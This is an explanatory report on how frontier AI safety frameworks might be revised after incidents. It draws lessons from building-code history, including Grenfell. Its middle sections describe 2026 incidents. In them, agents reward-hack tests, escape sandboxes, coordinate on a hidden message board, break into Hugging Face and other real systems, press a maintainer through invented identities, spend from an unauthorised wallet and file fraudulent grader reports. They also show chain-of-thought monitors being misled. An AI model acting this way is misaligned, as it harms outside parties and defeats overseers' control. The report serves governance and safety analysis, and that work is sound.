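# How frontier AI safety frameworks should be revised after incidents and near misses

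## Safety frameworks, building codes and how far they can be compared

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company that builds the most capable AI models sets out which abilities or behaviours it considers dangerous, how it will test for them and which safeguards it will require. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them. When drafted, the frameworks mostly covered harms that had not happened yet.

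In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The next month, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework. AI companies are new to changing safety rules after something goes wrong, but building and fire officials have done it for more than a century. Their record shows what prompts a change, how long it takes, who distorts it and when it goes too far. How useful that record is to AI developers and governments depends on how similar the two fields are.

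### What a framework contains

METR found nine elements that recur across companies' safety frameworks. The central one is the capability threshold, a level of ability (at cyberattack, say) at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Some of those safeguards protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copied them could run it. Other safeguards limit what users can get a released model to do. Most companies also name conditions in which they would stop a release or stop development. They say when they will test, and many promise to test hard enough to draw out everything a model can do, which the field calls elicitation. The remaining elements cover oversight and updates to the framework.

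Nine of the twelve companies had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and only seven committed to full elicitation. All twelve had safeguards for release, some form of accountability and a provision for updating. They had all therefore said in advance that their rules would change, but it is harder to tell what would prompt a change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, commits the company to reviewing its categories of risk "periodically or when we learn significant new information", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is significant.

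The cybersecurity section of the same document shows how thresholds trigger safeguards. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. At that level, OpenAI requires security controls that meet a stated standard, protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A model reaches Critical, a much higher threshold, if, given tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened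 target when a person supplies only the general goal.

For the Critical level, OpenAI required a halt to further development until the company had specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard, and it listed no safeguards in advance. A fire code would work similarly if it banned towers above a certain height until someone had worked out how to evacuate them. This is a reasonable way to write a code while such towers are still hypothetical.

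On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra, a model then in development, might have Critical cyber ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave that preliminary evidence and the Hugging Face intrusion as the company's reasons for strengthening safeguards. By then OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run and a significant share of its Astra and cyber research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. The company released the model on 3 September with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly strengthened protections. These included monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorised and training for Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more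 reliably, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The release came 27 days after the first public warning. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the partial pause satisfied the rule, because the rule requires a halt when a model has reached the threshold, and for most of August OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached it. The people who make that judgement are all part of the company's own structure. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

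OpenAI's framework is also the oldest of the three that matter most at the end of 2026. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, is still in force in early December as far as the public record shows, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI would rewrite it. The company was still rating new models High or Critical in mid-November. A separate document, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how its practices relate to the law, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, as Google DeepMind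 (2025) explains in a post it has since updated.

### How a building rule comes to bind

American legislators usually base building codes on a model code, a set of rules that a private body writes and that becomes law only when a government adopts it. The International Code Council (ICC), a nonprofit, publishes most model codes and reissues them every three years. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes standards that the ICC's codes refer to, and it also publishes its own model codes, including the National Electrical Code, which it reissues every three years.

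NIST's *Understanding Building Codes*, a guide from the US government's standards agency, describes how a discovery becomes a binding rule. Suppose an investigator learns from a collapse that a common steel connection is weaker than thought. The natural first step is to change the engineering standard for that connection. Volunteer committees write these standards and update them every three to six years, under guidelines that call for a balance of builders, manufacturers, officials and researchers so that no one group dominates. Once the new standard is out, the investigator proposes a change to the model code, which anyone may do. About a dozen experts chosen by the International Code Council (ICC) hear testimony and vote, and the public then comments on the proposal. The ICC's governmental members, largely building officials who work with the codes, cast the final vote at a second hearing.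 The revised code is typically published a year later.

Even then, nobody has to obey the new rule until a state or city adopts it, after which inspectors can enforce it. Some states and cities remove requirements they think too costly, while others make requirements stricter. NIST says that upgrading standards and model codes "normally takes many years". A standards committee that runs out of time on a question can put it off to the next edition, which generally adds three to six years.

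In England, the Building Regulations, which are law, set out what a building must achieve, often in a single sentence. External walls, for example, must "adequately resist the spread of fire". The government then issues guidance, the Approved Documents, on how to meet these requirements. A builder may depart from the guidance and show compliance some other way, though a court can count the departure against the builder if things go wrong. Unlike in the American system, the government does not have to persuade a private code council or wait for each city to adopt a revision, and the Approved Documents have never followed a three-year cycle. A minister can therefore revise the guidance quickly or leave it unchanged for a long time.

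### Incidents, near misses and revision lag

In AI, an incident is an event in which a system caused real harm or broke a safety boundary outside a harmless test, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. In building, it is usually clear what counts as an incident. For example, the fire at Grenfell Tower in London in June 2017 spread up the outside of the block through its cladding and killed 72 people.

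A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a late safeguard. In 1978 the structural engineer of the Citicorp Center, a new skyscraper in New York, concluded that a strong enough storm could break its bolted joints and bring the tower down. Crews welded steel plates over the joints at night, and no such storm came before they finished. The public learned of it only in 1995, so for seventeen years engineers elsewhere had little chance to learn from it. The nearest AI equivalent came in September 2026, when OpenAI's monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it closed the gap. A strict reader could call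 this an incident because the model got past a boundary, but no known harm followed and a safeguard worked, though late.

Near misses matter for revision because they teach lessons with less harm than a failure would cause. According to NIST, American building codes change after near failures as well as failures. In the petroleum industry, people who investigate incidents and near misses try to move hazards from an "unknown" column to a "known" one, where a manager has to sign off on the risk or plan for it. That example comes from *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster.

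Revision lag is the time from a failure, or from the first warning of it, to a changed rule in force. The lag can differ greatly depending on which starting point is used. England's ban on combustible materials in the outer walls of tall residential buildings took effect in December 2018, eighteen months after the Grenfell fire. The lag is more than five years if counted from March 2013, when a coroner who had examined an earlier London tower fire, at Lakanal House, wrote to ministers asking them to review the official fire guidance, including what it said about fire spreading over the outside of a building.

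Counting from July 2026, OpenAI had gone more than four months by early December with no replacement framework known to be in force. Its practice changed much faster than its framework. The Next Web reported that a new kind of monitoring, which samples every token (a word or fragment of a word) that a model handles, had covered all of Astra's work with tools since 7 August. A delay in revising a framework is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it seems, provided the company keeps up the practice without a written obligation to do so.

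### Where the comparison holds

AI safety frameworks and building codes both address failures that are rare and very harmful. OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few building failures cause that much harm, but code committees have a similar problem with tower fires. They see only a handful in a generation and have to learn as much as they can from each.

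Governments in both fields also rely on private experts to write the rules, because those experts know more. A city council cannot work out wind loads, and most legislatures could not define a Critical cyber model. But this arrangement also lets people with a stake in the rules help write them. NIST notes that the ICC does not strictly follow the national guidelines on balanced committees, though the ICC says it aims to represent different interests fairly.

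Lax safety rules can harm outsiders. The residents of Grenfell did not choose the cladding, and Hugging Face did not volunteer to be a target. Stricter rules burden outsiders too. Home buyers pay for sprinklers, and OpenAI has acknowledged, as Axios reported, that limiting Astra's cyber abilities will also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities. Any revision shifts these burdens among people who mostly had no say in it, and rule-writers in both fields can overlook either kind.

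### Where it weakens

The biggest institutional difference from building codes is that an AI developer does nearly every job itself. It writes the rule, adopts it, builds the product and inspects the result. Anthropic's published history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a small example. Reviewing the policy's first year in October 2024, the company found that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy clarified how to count the interval and lengthened it to six months. Anthropic disclosed the slip itself and argued that rushed testing is worse testing, which may well be right, but a builder who misses an inspection date cannot respond by moving the date. OpenAI has reserved more discretion for itself. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a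 high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Some separation of roles has begun to appear. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees have a say in who sits on the company's board, has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This is closer to an inspector's role than anything in the 2023 policy, but Anthropic itself granted the Trust this power.

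AI capabilities also change faster than building materials, which is a reason not to copy the building-code calendar directly. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Less than seventeen months later it rated Astra Critical. That change would fit between two editions of a model building code with more than a year to spare. A three-year cycle is tolerable for buildings in large part because steel and timber do not change this quickly.

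Developers revise their safety frameworks faster than building codes are revised. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. But frequent revisions don't necessarily reflect lessons from failures. The changes Anthropic describes for versions 3.1 to 3.3 include a clearer definition of one threshold, a revision of another, and the new powers for the trust. It doesn't attribute any of them to an incident.

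Fire services also count fires and deaths, so a building code committee can assess whether sprinklers reduced them. AI developers have almost no comparable data for the harms they worry about most. In OpenAI's case, this follows from how its framework defines the risks it tracks. A tracked risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the outcome in the same way with older tools, so there are no past cases to count. OpenAI acknowledges that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

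Collman and colleagues think developers should quantify their uncertainty anyway, as NASA does, and they criticise five frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 for not doing so. The criticism is now slightly out of date, because Anthropic's version 3.0 introduced reports meant to quantify risk across its deployed models. Such an estimate is still a judgement, however, and nobody can check it against a fall in the death rate after a framework is revised.

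The deepest difference between buildings and AI models is that a model, unlike a wall, may behave differently when it is being inspected. OpenAI's listed research concerns include "sandbagging", where a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use, and models that deceive their overseers or sabotage safeguards. Fifteen months before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI also wrote, in the table that defines its High cyber threshold, that a model able to bypass the company's sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Yet OpenAI was not running monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained afterwards. Ordinary building failures also combine a known hazard with a missing precaution, but a building hazard does not search for gaps in the precautions,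 as this model did. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI now tests its barriers by having teams of its own models try to break out of them.

Collman and colleagues write that a bridge can collapse, but even a catastrophic failure in construction "will not kill a billion people". Code-writers could learn from disasters because a city, a profession and a legislature survived each one. If the worst AI failures have no such limit, waiting for a failure before changing the rules is a bad strategy for the failures that matter most. That possibility also makes early warnings and near misses more valuable in AI than in construction. How much weight to give this argument depends on how likely unbounded failures are, and people in the field disagree sharply about that. The incidents of 2026 were bounded, and the building record is relevant to incidents like them.

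### What an analogy can establish

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz argues that most uses of the comparison in these works need only some common ground, and that only copying a policy directly from one field to the other requires close similarity. This is a response to critics, who often object that the two technologies are too different to compare.

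Looser comparisons can supply concepts or warnings. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. An example of a warning is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance, and Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals would see a similar plan for AI the same way. Old proposals can also reopen discussion of ambitious ones. Hatz also counts it as a finding when a policy that worked for nuclear weapons proves unsuitable for AI.

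Hatz's review included only works that make recommendations for AI based on a nuclear case or theory, so the sample leans towards people who find the comparison useful. It describes how analogies function in arguments but doesn't test whether the resulting advice was good. Given these limits, the review supports the modest position that an analogy can suggest what to look for and show that a certain kind of failure is possible.

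This gives a rough way to sort the evidence from building codes. Findings about how committees behave, how industries lobby and how officials treat an inconvenient warning have a fair chance of applying to AI companies, which also consist of people in organisations. Findings that rest on the properties of buildings, such as how long a rule can safely stand between revisions, are much less likely to apply. A case in which manufacturers delayed a fire rule for years can help a government recognise obstruction and know where in the process to expect it. Only AI cases can show how likely such obstruction is at an AI developer, or how long it would last, and so far there are few of them.

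## The AI incidents of 2026

Most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026 happened while developers were training or testing models, with no customer involved. To measure the most a model can do as a hacker, testers give it practice targets and switch off the filters that would normally stop it. They run the test in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have no connection to real systems. Between January and July, agents (models that work through long tasks on their own, using software tools) got into real systems or targeted real people during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Meta made a similar admission.

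### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July

On 12 May, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent could not get a file it needed for its task. It left a note on an internal server that stored software packages, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in the same server to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that an internal team had noticed some of this at about that time.

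On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test, saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out the server. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the leaders responsible for the response did not know the board existed or understand what it meant, although the staff on call had identified it a week earlier.

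By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in public data and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for answers to the test, ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026, cited in Jackson and Ford, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, 2026). An unreleased research model did most of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model running here with reduced safeguards, powered some of the agents.

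Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced the breach on 16 July, before either company knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents, which also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters that day. The staff connected this activity to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note.

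### The causes OpenAI named

The agents were cheating on the test, and OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded similar behavior. In reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward when its work passes a check, so it can learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

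The agents also rarely gave up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those 198 may have no solution. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that put more reasoning into a task were also more likely to use the board. Agents reason for longer when they are stuck on an impossible task, so these figures can't separate the effect of impossibility on board use from the effect of the extra time.

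Breaking into Hugging Face did not raise the scores of most of the agents, because they already had the string of text that counted as an answer. Some had read online that the test also checked how a model had found the answer, but OpenAI's version made no such check.

OpenAI traced the unauthorised communication to having trained its models to work in teams through an approved tool. In rare cases, models carried the habit into settings where the tool was switched off. Agents then took on one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after treating another agent's "GO" post, which set a six-minute deadline, as permission. Some agents read the board and declined to take part.

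The remaining cause was a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI had improved those monitors with hindsight, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, the staff on call received an alert and let the run continue.

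In its technical report, OpenAI called the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Anthropic had already reported break-ins by models working alone.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed the break-ins.

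All three cases arose in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models had no sandbox to break out of.

The case with the most serious effects involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it was supposed to attack shared a name with a real company's website. In four runs Claude attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In every run Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but carried on.

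Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. The package was available for about an hour, and it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

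Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which the model itself does not behave as intended. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic had largely taken that at face value. It withdrew that judgement in a later assessment. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

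This was a substantial change of view within weeks, and it makes other early accounts, including OpenAI's, look provisional too. Anthropic's researchers also found that their new monitor, which reads the chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor. OpenAI's confidence in the same kind of monitoring may therefore be too high, at least when a model has reasoned its way to a false conclusion.

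A fourth incident happened in January 2026, during a test by the same outside company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a way to abort its task, then broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic missed a set of transcripts in its first search and found the incident only in August, while gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

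### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's testers had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

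In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several online identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff shut down every run within an hour. AISI reported the incident on 4 August. It had found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

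Some of the causes in OpenAI's case recurred here. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task, so removing impossible tasks would probably reduce this behaviour without ending it.

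### The cases that came out later

On 4 September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Its leaders had known about the episode for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents (quoted in Gizmodo, *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*).

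*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described the first six reports under the new approach, which OpenAI published on 16 September. By 16 October its disclosure page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. OpenAI had often learned of them late. The four cases it added in mid-October all happened in June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September.

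OpenAI marked two of those four as critical. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website that OpenAI did not name and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Its reasoning included doubts, several times, about whether this was ethical. The automated grader scoring the task did not consistently flag the behaviour, so here again training could miss behaviour it needed to discourage. In the other critical case, a model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems. On 26 June, another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete a task. In the 6 October case, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

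In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), and the prime minister called the direct effects minor. The breach may be the hospital-bed case, since the month and the type of site match.

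The 19 cases are the ones OpenAI found and chose to publish, so nobody can work out from them how often its agents misbehave. The cluster in May and June might equally reflect the models in training at the time or where OpenAI looked hardest after July.

### Incidents, near misses and the clauses that applied

The table lists the main events as incidents or near misses, with the part of the developer's framework that came closest to covering each one. For OpenAI, that part is usually the *Preparedness Framework*'s requirement for safeguards before large-scale internal use.

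| Event | Date in 2026 | Type | Closest clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet and take over an internal server | 26 May to 4 July | Incident | Internal-use safeguards (disputed) |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 to 13 July | Incident | Critical threshold and internal-use safeguards (both disputed) |
| Four sets of break-ins by Claude models | January, and from April | Incidents | None cited in Anthropic's July and August posts |
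| AISI's hacking exercise | 25 to 28 July | Near miss | None, as AISI is not a developer |
| Posts on the German wiki | Before September | Incident | Internal-use safeguards, at most |
| Medicare portal breach | June | Incident | Internal-use safeguards, at most |
| Payment from a stranger's wallet | 26 June | Incident | Internal-use safeguards, at most |
| OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | September | Near miss | Internal-use safeguards, at most |
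| Grader's attempt to upload fraudulent reports | 6 October | Near miss | Internal-use safeguards, at most |

OpenAI's first incident in the Hugging Face sequence occurred on 26 May. That day, agents crossed from a sandbox to the internet, and agents in an unrelated run used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls events in this period early signals, which makes them sound milder than they were. The note of 12 May was only a near miss, because the agent used access that OpenAI had given it and harmed nobody.

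AISI calls its own case an incident, and it has some reason to, because its agents broke GitHub's terms of service and left material there that had to be removed. But AISI had allowed internet access and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, so they did not cross any boundary it had set. A cautious maintainer prevented the worst of the harm.

Within days of the disclosure, people were arguing over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. One dispute was about the Critical threshold for cyber ability, at which the framework requires a halt to development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported for Fortune that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the research model appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but thought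 the point could be disputed, because the definition calls for working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the attacks on Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind.

The framework's other route to Critical, a new kind of attack on a hardened target, has no severity test. Calvin and Johnson's reading is stronger on that basis, although people could still dispute how new the attack was and how well defended Hugging Face was. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) promised a review under the framework by its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. Its technical report says the investigation and remedies went through those bodies, but gives no cyber rating for the research model.

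The other part of the dispute, about safeguards for internal use, dates back to February, when critics said OpenAI had not put the required protections in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which that model had not demonstrated. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days, and Johnson argued that OpenAI could no longer rely on its February answer.

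The risk from a misbehaving model grows with the number of copies running, and hundreds of agents took part in this attack. If scale is measured by the number of copies, the research model was in large-scale use, so the requirement applied. OpenAI had not met it, because neither its monitors nor its other production safeguards covered the tests. OpenAI could still argue that the model was never in large-scale use because only a small number of its staff had access to it, which would be a reasonable defence if scale meant the number of users.

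OpenAI might also say that a test isn't a deployment. That would be a fair reading of the text, but it would expose a problem with the framework. A model's capability rating determines which safeguards it needs, and that rating depends on tests run with safeguards switched off. The model is therefore least protected during testing, before its developer knows much about what it can do.

Anthropic had much the same gap. In April it had started a company-wide effort to strengthen security, but the work missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all", according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

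OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet the company's legal duties, comes closer to describing what happened. Its definition of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls, or doing something on its own that would be theft if a person did it. But it covers internally used models only "in some cases", and the severe harms it is meant to prevent include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far more than any event in the table caused.

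In the same document, OpenAI commits to a plan for detecting, triaging and investigating many kinds of safety incidents. After the intrusion, OpenAI began adding a protocol for model misbehaviour to that plan. The protocol includes rules that the staff on call on 27 June did not have, covering when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

AISI had guidelines for setting up sandboxes and had judged, with earlier models, that the risk of open internet access was acceptable. It now says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

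## Deciding which events trigger a review

In late May and again on 27 June, some OpenAI staff saw what the company's agents were doing, but the runs continued. Similarly, English building officials had repeated evidence from 1991 that fire could spread up the outside of a tall building through its cladding, but they still had not fixed the guidance on outside walls when 72 people died in the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017.

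### The fires before Grenfell

On 5 April 1991 a fire started in a rubbish area at the foot of Knowsley Heights, an eleven-storey block of flats in Merseyside. When firefighters arrived, one whole side was burning. Everyone got out alive, partly because the flames had gone up an unoccupied part of the building, away from the escape route.

The cladding was glass-reinforced plastic, which burns, but it had a Class 0 rating, which the official guidance accepted for cladding on tall buildings. Class 0 is based on small-scale tests of how flame spreads across a surface and how much the material adds to a fire. A combustible material can pass both. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), then a government laboratory, investigated the fire. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), its investigators probably took Class 0 to mean non-combustible. They drew attention to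 the lack of barriers in the gap behind the panels and wrote nothing about whether the panels themselves had fed the fire.

This near miss led the government to revise its guidance in 1992. The revision strengthened the advice on barriers and asked for a Class 0 surface on both sides of the panels on buildings over 20 metres, but it did not fix the main weakness. In 1994 Raymond Connolly of BRE tested ten cladding systems on a nine-metre rig. In one test, of Class 0 panels with no barriers behind them, flames reached the top within 15 minutes. Connolly concluded that small-scale tests did not reflect the danger of a complete system, but the government kept Class 0.

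In 1999 a fire spread up the outside of Garnock Court, a tower block in Scotland, and killed one man. In 2001 government officials and the Building Research Establishment learned from tests that panels with a Class 0 surface and a polyethylene core could perform very badly in a fire.

On 3 July 2009, six people died in a fire at Lakanal House in south London. The fire spread downwards as well as upwards, which BRE's investigators thought unusual. Eleven days later Brian Martin, the official who knew the fire guidance in most detail, told an outside consultant that he didn't think it would need to change. BRE had not yet begun to compare the fire with the guidance. By the end of the month, Martin had told its investigators that they didn't need to visit the building again. Tests in November found that the panels under the windows fell well short of Class 0. Officials concluded that the builders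 had not followed the guidance, and that the guidance was probably sound.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry thought this reasoning was incomplete, because builders may fail to follow guidance that they can't understand. At the Lakanal inquests, an expert surveyor first testified that the panels needed to resist fire for 30 minutes, then said 120 minutes, and finally said that they needed no fire resistance. Martin told the coroner that most professionals could apply the guidance without much difficulty, but a few weeks earlier he had told a colleague that people needed to read it two or three times to understand it.

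### The review nobody finished

The inquests ended on 28 March 2013, and the coroner wrote to the government the same day. She called Approved Document B, the fire guidance, "a most difficult document to use". She asked the government to make sure it gave clear advice on fire spreading over outside walls, used language that people throughout the building trade could follow, and helped people refurbishing older blocks.

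The law required a written reply, and the coroner received one within eight weeks. In it, Eric Pickles, the minister in charge, promised a new edition in 2016 or 2017 but did not make clear which of her requests he accepted. No law or internal rule set a deadline for finishing the review.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that officials then turned a request about one part of the guidance into a review of the whole document, and never offered ministers the option of revising that part alone. They believed the work wasn't urgent because the 2006 edition had already dealt with much of the problem, but they didn't explain this to ministers or the coroner. By June 2014 they were telling a new minister that the department had rejected the coroner's main request, although Pickles thought he had accepted it.

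Another housing project then took up the department's staff until March 2015. That summer, officials expanded the job again by merging the fire review into a review of all the building regulations, which they expected to last until October 2019. They did so partly because of the government's policy on cutting regulation. From January 2013, departments had to remove two burdens on business for each one they added, and officials understood that merely clarifying the wording counted as a burden, because firms would have to spend time learning it. Pickles told the Inquiry that it was "ludicrous" to think the policy applied to building regulations. The Inquiry preferred the officials' account, because documents from the time supported it.

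The department had no procedure for recording a coroner's recommendations or progress on them. Four junior ministers held the post in turn, and two of them apparently never saw the coroner's letter. A parliamentary group on fire safety wrote to the department at least 14 times between March 2014 and April 2017. In August 2014 the group detailed what it thought was wrong with Class 0. The minister replied that nothing he had seen or heard suggested that changes were urgent. In April 2017 another minister approved a discussion paper that would have moved the review forward, but a general election intervened, and the officials in charge said his approval never reached them.

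A fire broke out in a kitchen at Grenfell Tower just before one in the morning on 14 June 2017. Fire could not bring down the tower's concrete structure, but a refurbishment completed the year before had covered it in metal panels with a polyethylene core. The fire was out of control within a few hours. The Inquiry found no single cause and criticised many organisations, including companies that made the cladding and insulation.

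Even if a new edition had appeared on time in 2016 or 2017, it would probably have come too late to change the choice of panels. A narrow review begun in 2013 would have had a better chance, though Lakanal House differed from Grenfell in some respects. The Inquiry concluded only that lessons from Lakanal might have made the rules clearer and stronger before the refurbishment.

### Two ways of collecting warnings

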